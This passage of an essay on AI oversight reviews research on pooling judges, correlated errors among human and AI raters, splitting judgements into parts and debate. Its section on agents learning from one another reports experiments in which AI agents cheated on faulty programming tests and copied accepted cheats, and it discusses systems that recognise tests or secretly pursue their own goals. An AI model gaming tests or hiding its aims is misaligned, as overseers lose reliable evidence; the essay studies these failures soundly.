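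Confidence weighting suited this task because people's failures to see the patch were mostly independent. Asher Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested what happens when people tend to make the same mistake. He paired participants who had never spoken to each other and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer. On questions that most people got right, this produced the same kind of gain that Bahrami's pairs had achieved by talking, but on questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member alone.

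Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how popular an answer is, not whether it is correct. Whatever makes an answer attractive to most people also makes them feel sure of it. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose a wrong answer with an average confidence of 80%, while the other 30 choose the right one with an average confidence of 65%. Weighting the votes by confidence strengthens the shared error, raising the wrong answer's share from 70% to 74%.

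Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to sometimes recover the correct answer when most people are wrong. They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which many people wrongly believe because the city is large and famous.

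Suppose 65% of people say yes, and on average they expect 90% of others to agree. The 35% who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg. They also know that many people get this wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then 83% "yes" and 17% "no". The actual vote for "no" is 35%, about twice what people predicted, so the method picks "no" even though it lost the vote.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and estimates of art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It can correct an error that most people share, provided that a minority knows the answer and understands what the majority believes. If every planner expects a tram line to take four years when it will take seven, the method cannot correct the error, because nobody votes for the right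 answer. Nor can it help with a question about an AI system that no human rater understands.

### Which biases do people share?

Biases differ greatly in how many people they affect. The table below sorts some common errors accordingly.

| Who makes the error | Examples | Effect of pooling more judges |
|---|---|---|
| Particular individuals | Misreading a document; disliking one proposal because of a personal experience | The errors tend to cancel |
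| Members of a group | Favouring one's own group; accepting an argument because it fits the group's beliefs; preferring the methods of one's profession | Helps only if the panel includes people outside the group |
| Nearly everyone | Underestimating how long a job will take; choosing the favourite against a point spread; moving an estimate towards a number one has just seen | The bias remains |

Which row an error belongs in depends partly on who is on the panel. A preference for trams may be common among transit planners but rare among residents. If all the judges are planners, nearly all of them may share the preference.

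Adding people from outside the group may remove only part of the bias. If planners overrate trams by ten points and residents underrate them by ten, an equal mix gives the right average. If residents are unbiased, the same mix still overrates trams by five points. Developers could correct the remaining error only if they knew which group was right, and they can't learn that from the disagreement between the groups.

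A bias that affects everyone can still produce different errors in different people. In *anchoring*, people move their estimates towards a number they have recently seen, even an irrelevant one, so two people who see different numbers can err in different directions. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before recommending a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 recommended 5.28 months on average, and those who rolled 9 recommended 7.81.

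If every member of a panel rolls 9, they will all be too severe. If half roll 3 and half roll 9, the two effects partly cancel. Developers can use this by randomising anything that might bias the raters, such as which of two answers comes first. Kohli (2026) did this in a study of AI judges that all tended to prefer the answer shown first. Randomising the order stops the bias from consistently favouring one side, though each judge is still as biased as before.

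Debate makes anchoring errors harder to average out across judges, because a debater chooses which number to mention first and every judge who reads the debate sees the same one. Training would favour the number that moves the most judges in the debater's direction.

### Whether expertise helps

The dice experiment suggests that legal training doesn't prevent anchoring. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges and found the same effect with a more realistic number. The judges read about a man with severe injuries and said how much compensation he should get. Some also read that the defendant had asked the court to dismiss the case, claiming it was worth less than $75,000, which had no merit given the injuries. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the rest.

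The judges resisted some other biases better than people without legal training, so experience seems to help with some kinds of mistake but not others. Developers therefore can't assume that an expert is unbiased because of their profession, and would have to test for each bias separately.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of information that courts use but risk-assessment software doesn't. One is relevant detail that official records leave out, such as a defendant's remorse. The other, which the paper calls noise, is irrelevant or barely relevant detail, such as how the defendant behaves in court or how tired the judge is. On a panel, each judge may be tired at a different time, but all of them see the same defendant, so a misleading impression could sway the whole panel.

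A group of experts also provides fewer independent judgments than it has members. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine received the same five pieces of information and forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes the 13 worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors, 0.82 to 0.96 among economic models and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

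These correlations are between forecasts, not errors, so experts may agree partly because they are right. They may also agree because they had the same training, read the same reports and use the same methods. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, the correlation between pieces of evidence has the largest effect on the correlation between experts' judgments. For example, if expensive transit projects usually take longer to build, a reviewer who looks only at construction cost and another who looks only at construction time will still give highly correlated ratings.

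A panel of less accurate judges can therefore beat a panel of better ones. Let *v* be the correlation between one judge's forecasts and the outcomes. The correlation for the panel's average forecast is *v* multiplied by the square root of the effective number of judges. For ten experts with *v* = 0.6 whose forecasts correlate with each other at 0.8, this is 0.66. For ten less accurate judges with *v* = 0.5 whose forecasts correlate at only 0.3, it is 0.82.

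This is a reason to choose judges with different training and evidence, even if each judge is somewhat less accurate. However, the model assumes that the judges have no bias on average, so mixing backgrounds won't help with an error that all the backgrounds share.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers can use AI models from several companies as judges for much less than a panel of experts would cost. How much the additional judges help depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

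*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

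An AI judge that believes a wrong answer will mark other models correct for giving it. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overestimated the accuracy of weaker models and underestimated that of stronger models, which knew answers the judge didn't.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, so if this trend continues, the models people most want to use as judges will be the least independent.

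In the same study, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger model improved more when the two models had made different mistakes before training, although differences in accuracy explained part of this. The weaker model could apparently pass on knowledge that the stronger one lacked.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated how many independent judges a panel of nine AI judges from seven companies was worth. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time.

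When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar, and weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped.

Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on such tasks. That suggests people's errors are more independent than those of AI models, but the comparison favours people because the study took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

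Larger panels don't correct errors that their members share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

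Correlations between pairs of judges can also understate how often a whole panel fails at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time. In one case, either none of them or exactly two are wrong on each question, with all four possible patterns equally likely. Any two judges' errors are then independent, and all three judges are never wrong together. In another case, either exactly one or all three are wrong, again with the four patterns equally likely. Any two judges' errors are still independent, but all three judges are wrong together a quarter of the time.

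Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so it is fairly uncertain. No vote among the models' answers, however weighted, can be right on a problem that every model gets wrong.

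Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, this happens at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The formula shows why the gain is small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the drop in correlation cuts their shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping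 the correlation at 0.36 would cut them to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each of two models about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, each model's answers are consistent, so the shared error goes undetected. Checking whether people answer consistently about survival and death rates has the same limit, because people can be consistently wrong.

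Errors may be more independent on panels that combine people and AI than on panels of either alone. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the groups of raters and the AI model often erred on different items. But models learn from human writing and ratings, so they can pick up human biases. Goel and colleagues note that some known faults of AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers, also appear in human raters. Adding AI judges to a human panel would do little to correct a bias that the models had learned from people.

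### Agents that learn from one another's mistakes

AI models can also lose whatever independence they have by working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents worked on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating by writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the test or submit a correct program that failed it.

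When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. Labeling the cheat as rejected by the system gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer checked the work and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because acceptance may act as permission and because the record shows them a method that works. The experiments support both explanations, since agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones but still copied many rejected ones. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

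Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These experiments show that testing agents one at a time can make their failures look rare and independent when they would be neither in a team. The experiments used only programming tasks, and most began with a planted cheat, so we can't tell from them how often cheating spreads in ordinary use.

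The obvious precaution is to have AI judges and assistants record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, as with the students in Zurich. But this can also block corrections, which spread through the same channels as mistakes. In one experiment with a cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings were less effective once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

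## Whether splitting a judgement into parts removes bias

Judges who record their verdicts separately can't copy one another's mistakes. Splitting the judgement can separate them further by giving each judge only part of the question. A judge who never sees the whole question can't be swayed by a first impression of it, but also can't tell what the other parts have left out. Psychologists have studied splitting judgements since the 1970s, but mostly by having one person answer all the parts.

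### Estimating in parts

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an early experiment with 151 people. About half estimated quantities directly, and the rest estimated them in parts. One question was how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. Estimates made in parts were more accurate, especially where people knew little about the subject.

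In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that the benefit of splitting a judgement into parts depended on the question, and tested this on 280 people with ten questions. People who split a question estimated several quantities, which the researchers then combined, mostly by multiplying. Someone could estimate a tram line's passengers this way, by multiplying the number of people living nearby by the share who would use it. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so if the true value is 100, estimates of 50 and 200 are both wrong by a factor of 2.

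| Question | Typical error, direct estimate | Typical error, estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| US road accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Splitting a judgement into parts improved estimates on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or more, but made them worse on three of the four with small answers.

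The question about road accidents gives good evidence that splitting can remove a bias. The true figure was 24.1 million, but three-quarters of the direct estimates were below about 1.5 million, so asking more people would not have helped. When people estimated the figure in parts, their answers varied more but no longer fell so far to one side of the truth. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people have little feel for very large numbers, so they choose a number that sounds more reasonable. Splitting lets them work with smaller or more familiar numbers.

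On the question about immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the whole, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. It also matters whether the errors in the parts are in the same direction. If someone overestimates two quantities by 20% each, the product is 44% too high.

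Splitting a forecast into parts is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post about forecasting, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that found few experiments comparing split forecasts with direct ones. According to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering the extra questions tires people.

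The post also cites several writers who argue that multiplying the probabilities of all the steps an event requires makes the event seem too unlikely. Suppose an accident requires seven things to happen, and each has a 95% chance once the previous one has happened, so the accident has a 70% chance. A cautious forecaster who says 80% for each step gets 21%, less than a third of the true probability, even though no single estimate is far off.

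### Scoring each part before judging the whole

Splitting can also limit how far one impression affects the rest of a judgement. In 1956 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, saw that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their performance poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better. The interviewers' intuition also became useful once they had scored the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

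*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) recommends a similar procedure for business decisions. A company lists in advance the few qualities that matter. People then rate each quality independently, on its own evidence, and discuss the overall decision only after completing all the ratings. One purpose is to reduce the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of others. For example, investors who have just seen an impressive product demonstration may rate the company's managers too highly.

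Dividing the work between people could reduce the halo effect further. Kahneman's interviewers still met the whole recruit, but someone checking a transit design's budget doesn't have to see the attractive drawings of its stations.

Dozens of studies support structured job interviews, but for strategic decisions the evidence in the article is mostly the early impressions of one venture capital firm, where the effects will take years to measure. Kahneman and colleagues accept that the procedure cannot eliminate these biases entirely. It does not correct a bias within a single rating, such as a general tendency to underestimate costs, and it depends on someone having listed the right qualities.

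### How a list changes the answer

Listing the parts can introduce a new bias. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so an event's description can change how likely it seems. "Death in an accident" usually seems less likely than "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", although the two mean the same thing. Psychologists call listing the possibilities *unpacking*. It can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make those they had already considered more prominent.

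Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when some of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", to which they assigned 50% on average. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses. They assigned a total of 69% to those three and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

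The researchers also described a heart attack patient to 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each doctor for the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for between one and ten years, or living longer. The average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether a patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. The inflated total therefore appears when people compare one specific possibility with several unspecified ones.

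Unpacking can change decisions as well as probabilities. In another case, 32% of medical students recommended a brain scan after reading a list of five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% of those who read only the mildest one.

A procedure could make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each by their total. In the heart attack case, the 69% would become 42%. But this doesn't help if the list describes some possibilities in more detail than others. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people considered a cause more important when it appeared as two items instead of one. Someone who chooses the sub-questions could therefore make a danger look larger by dividing it into more parts. Listing only unusual examples can have the opposite effect. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which requires the person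 writing the list to treat them all fairly.

### What people miss when a branch is absent

The 1978 study is better known for what people failed to notice. It used a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides the ways something can fail into categories and then into specific causes. Engineers use such trees to assess the risks of nuclear plants and other complex systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the study's tree, which was for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures came from each branch.

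People who saw a full tree of reasons a car might fail to start put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have moved those causes to "all other problems", raising it to 46.8%, but they put it at 14.0% and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

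Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did somewhat better than the students. With the same branches missing, they put 21.5% under "all other problems" when they should have put 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students, but the difference seems larger than that, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to the right place and the students about 16%. However, there were fewer than 20 mechanics in each group, and even they misplaced more than half of the missing share.

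In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested why this happens. The main reason was that people failed to think of the missing causes. Unclear categories made the problem worse, because people couldn't tell where a cause belonged. Russo and Kolzow found no sign that people ignored the missing causes because they trusted whoever had drawn the tree.

When a judgement is split into sub-questions, ending the list with "anything else?" offers weak protection against omissions. A person who sees a tidy list of sub-questions about a transit design will probably underestimate the risk from everything it leaves out. Asking a second person to write a separate list without seeing the first should work better, because a risk is then missed only if both lists omit it.

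### Judging an argument one step at a time

Most of these experiments gave the whole problem to one person. The research lab Ought tested whether a group could solve problems when each member saw only a small piece. In its early trials in 2018, small groups spent seven one-hour sessions mostly on reading comprehension questions. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours. In a separate trial, people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each for ten minutes, and solved 4 of 40. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so Ought drew few conclusions from the failures.

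Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports a more informative experiment. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert, who had also read the review, picked quotations to rebut each step.

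The judges assessed one step at a time, without reading the review. Some judges saw quotations and estimated how likely a sub-claim was, given those quotations. Others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements: 1,552 on the 207 steps of the full arguments, 344 on a shorter version with quotations but no sub-claims, and 826 on the claims alone. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance, giving both true and false claims a median probability of 50%.

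With the full arguments, the procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for the shorter arguments. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

Ought chose the settings behind those figures after seeing the data, and chose them to keep false claims out. For the full arguments, a step failed if its lowest rating, or one close to the lowest, was below 23%, so a single sceptical judge could cause an argument to be rejected. Under a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if about three-quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, accuracy fell to 59%.

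The results were this sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe claims. On most steps the average rating was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. Splitting the argument did not remove this bias, which was present at every step. The strict rule made up for it, but Ought could only find that rule because it knew which claims were true.

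Ought also examined nine false claims that got through under the more ordinary rule. In eight of them, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence, much as people overlook missing branches in a fault tree. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They didn't include the claim that the politics was what excited him, and in fact he was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation could show that something was missing.

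Other arguments failed because the evidence couldn't fit into one step. In 6 of the 12 cases where the procedure rejected a true claim, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a critic may praise a film for a whole paragraph without saying in any one sentence that it is good. Shi and colleagues describe a similar failure in a more recent experiment. Delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but missed whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

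Ought's experiment is weak evidence about whether splitting reduces bias. No group judged the complete argument at once, so we can't tell whether judging it in steps was better than judging it whole. The improvement over chance may have come just from seeing quotations. Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. The difference between the full and shorter arguments was too small to show that more splitting helped.

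### Judgement calls inside the parts

Ought hoped that smaller steps would be easier to judge, but many still required people to weigh fine points of wording. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety assessments of AI systems have the same difficulty, because experts may disagree about some of the sub-questions. MacGregor and Armstrong's condition implies that splitting gains nothing if these sub-questions are as hard as the original question.

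Even tasks that look mechanical can contain judgements of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The agents have to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what the model does and decide how to present it. A reviewer who receives the result as a single sub-answer, such as "no deception found in 500 trials", may not see any of these choices. If the agents looked for the wrong behaviours, the reviewer can learn very little even from an accurate answer.

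### Ten tests that share a flaw

Correct sub-answers can also lead to a wrong conclusion if someone combines them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the next AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Treating the papers as independent evidence makes the risk look low, but all ten may be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI models behave.

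A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a safe system always passes a certain kind of test, an unsafe one passes half the time, and before testing there is a 50% chance that the system is unsafe. Let *p* be the probability that an unsafe system passes every test. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is unsafe after passing them all is

0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.5) = *p* / (1 + *p*)

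If the tests are independent, an unsafe system has a 1 in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) chance of passing all ten. If a system does pass all ten, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every system pass. For example, the system may recognise all of them as tests. An unsafe system then passes all ten with probability 0.2 + 0.8/1,024, or about 0.201, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls only to about 17%.

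| Tests passed | Chance the system is unsafe, if tests are independent | Chance the system is unsafe, with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 17% |

The possible flaw makes little difference after one test, so a person who reviews a single test has no strong reason to worry about it. After ten tests, it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

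Allowing for the flaw within each test doesn't solve the problem. A careful reviewer might work out that, with a 20% chance of a flaw, an unsafe system passes any one test 60% of the time instead of 50%. But if someone then multiplies ten such answers as though the tests were independent, the risk comes out at 0.6% instead of 17%. Each answer is correct, and the error comes entirely from combining them.

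Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems. A single fire damaged all five because their control cables ran too close together.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods combine answers too simply. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and the right way to do so depends on how the errors in the parts are related. That relationship can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't do so fail together.

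They suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram from safety engineering that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. They also propose having an AI agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies, so that people have fewer pieces to check and combine. These ideas could help with dependencies that someone has identified. In the calculation, passing a single test of a different kind, which doesn't share the flaw, would cut the risk from 17% to 9%, while ninety more of the original tests would barely change the risk.

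But someone has to estimate the 20% chance of a shared flaw, and the result depends almost entirely on that estimate. If optimistic reviewers put it at 2%, the calculated risk is 2%. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people will tend to guess too low, since a flaw nobody has identified belongs under "all other problems".

### Biases that return in every part

This kind of optimism is hard to remove by splitting a judgement into parts, because it can affect each part as easily as the whole. Suppose people expect to finish a 100-day job in 70 days. If they divide it into four 25-day stages and underestimate each by the same 30%, they will estimate 17.5 days per stage, which still totals 70. Splitting the job might remind them of work they had forgotten, which would lengthen the estimate, but it wouldn't change how they judge the work they had remembered.

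Adding parts that share a 30% bias leaves the total with the same 30% bias. Multiplying them can make the bias much larger, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a handbook chapter, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. If planners overestimate by 20% each of the number of people living near a tram line, the share who will use it and the number of trips each user will take, their passenger forecast will be 73% too high.

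Overconfidence also persists when people split a judgement into parts. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997), Connolly and Dean had advanced programming students estimate how long their own projects would take, both as a whole and by subtask, and give ranges of likely times. Almost half of the actual times fell at extremes that the students had given only a 1% chance, and dividing the projects into subtasks didn't make the ranges more realistic. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who worked in parts expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 9% were. People who estimated directly expected 39%, and 11% were, so splitting reduced overconfidence only slightly.

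Splitting works best against a bias that depends on information most of the parts don't need. A reviewer can't favour a familiar name, an attractive drawing or the design the rest of the team prefers if the reviewer never sees it. Checking the logic of an argument without knowing what it is about prevents belief bias in the same way. These biases can return when someone combines the sub-answers, so whoever does this should also see as little irrelevant information as possible.

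If a bias comes from how people answer a certain kind of question, it will return whenever one of the parts is a question of that kind. Splitting removed the error about road accidents because it replaced a question about a huge, unfamiliar number with questions of another kind. Dividing a forecast into smaller forecasts doesn't change the kind of question, but asking for the records of earlier tram lines does. Even if nobody has built a network like the proposed one, some of its parts will have a history that reviewers can check.

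## Whether opposing arguments move people towards the truth

Someone has to point reviewers to that history, and in a debate the opponent has an incentive to do so. Even then, a reviewer who is already convinced may not change their mind. Psychologists began studying how people respond to opposing possibilities and arguments long before AI systems could supply them.

### Considering the opposite

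In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston proposed that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite, and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

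The result is encouraging for debate because an opponent gives judges a specific alternative, whereas a general warning leaves them to find one themselves. It also suggests that the opponent in the résumé debate might do better by asking the judge to imagine the same application under a different name than by telling them not to be prejudiced.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that considering the opposite also helps with anchoring, the bias that affected legal professionals in the dice experiment. When experts listed arguments against a number they had been given, the number influenced their estimates less. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite added together. This suggests that opposing arguments offset an anchor's effect but don't prevent it.

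### When a correct minority persuades a group

Considering the opposite helps only if people recognise the better possibility once they think of it. Experiments with groups show how much that recognition depends on the problem.

In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but no letter behind the 4 could break it.

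Most people get the Wason selection task wrong on their own. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 70% to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

Some of Moshman and Geil's groups probably worked out the answer even though no member had known it at the start. Suppose one person in ten can solve the task alone, and people work in groups of five. If the majority decided, fewer than 1% of groups would be right, so voting can't explain their results. If a single correct member always persuaded the others, 41% would be right (1 − 0.9⁵), and the actual groups did better than that.

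The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that a correct minority tends to prevail when its members can demonstrate their answer. This requires the group to agree on what counts as a solution and to have enough information to find it. The members who are right must be able and willing to explain their answer, and the others must be able to recognise that it is right. The card task meets these conditions, since anyone can see that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The choice between a shorter commute for some passengers and a lower fare for others doesn't meet them, because people can disagree about it without anyone having made a mistake.

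In 1996 Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer found that groups can be more or less biased than individuals, depending on how common the bias is and, above all, on how the group reaches its decision. The table shows why, for groups of five whose members start with independent answers.

| Individuals who make the error | Groups that make it, if the majority decides | Groups that make it, if one correct member persuades the rest |
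|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

A majority vote makes a common error more common, but a member who can demonstrate the correct answer makes the error rarer, even if nine in ten people start with it.

Debate has an advantage over these groups because one side always argues for the right answer, if it is one of the two candidates. Most groups in the table's last row fail because nobody in them is right, which can't happen in such a debate. But debate can correct a bias only if someone can show the judge the error in a way the judge recognises. An opponent can show planners that their last ten tram lines took seven years to build, not four. If reviewers are too optimistic about a new safety scheme, an opponent may have no evidence that shows the error as clearly as turning over the 7 card does.

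Unlike members of a discussion group, debaters also want different outcomes. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) tested whether this matters by replacing discussion of the card task with competitive auctions. People learned as much from the auctions as from group discussion, and the learning carried over to new problems. This suggests that competition need not prevent people from finding the truth. However, participants improved partly because their payoffs showed them how well they had done, and a judge can't get such feedback on a question whose answer nobody knows.

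Moshman also points out that groups can be less rational than their members, depending on their size, their circumstances and how well they function.

### OpenAI's debates about physics

Even when a debater knows how to demonstrate an error, the judge must be able to follow the demonstration in the time available. *Writeup* describes how often judges couldn't do so in debates between people that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The project led to their later work on obfuscated arguments.

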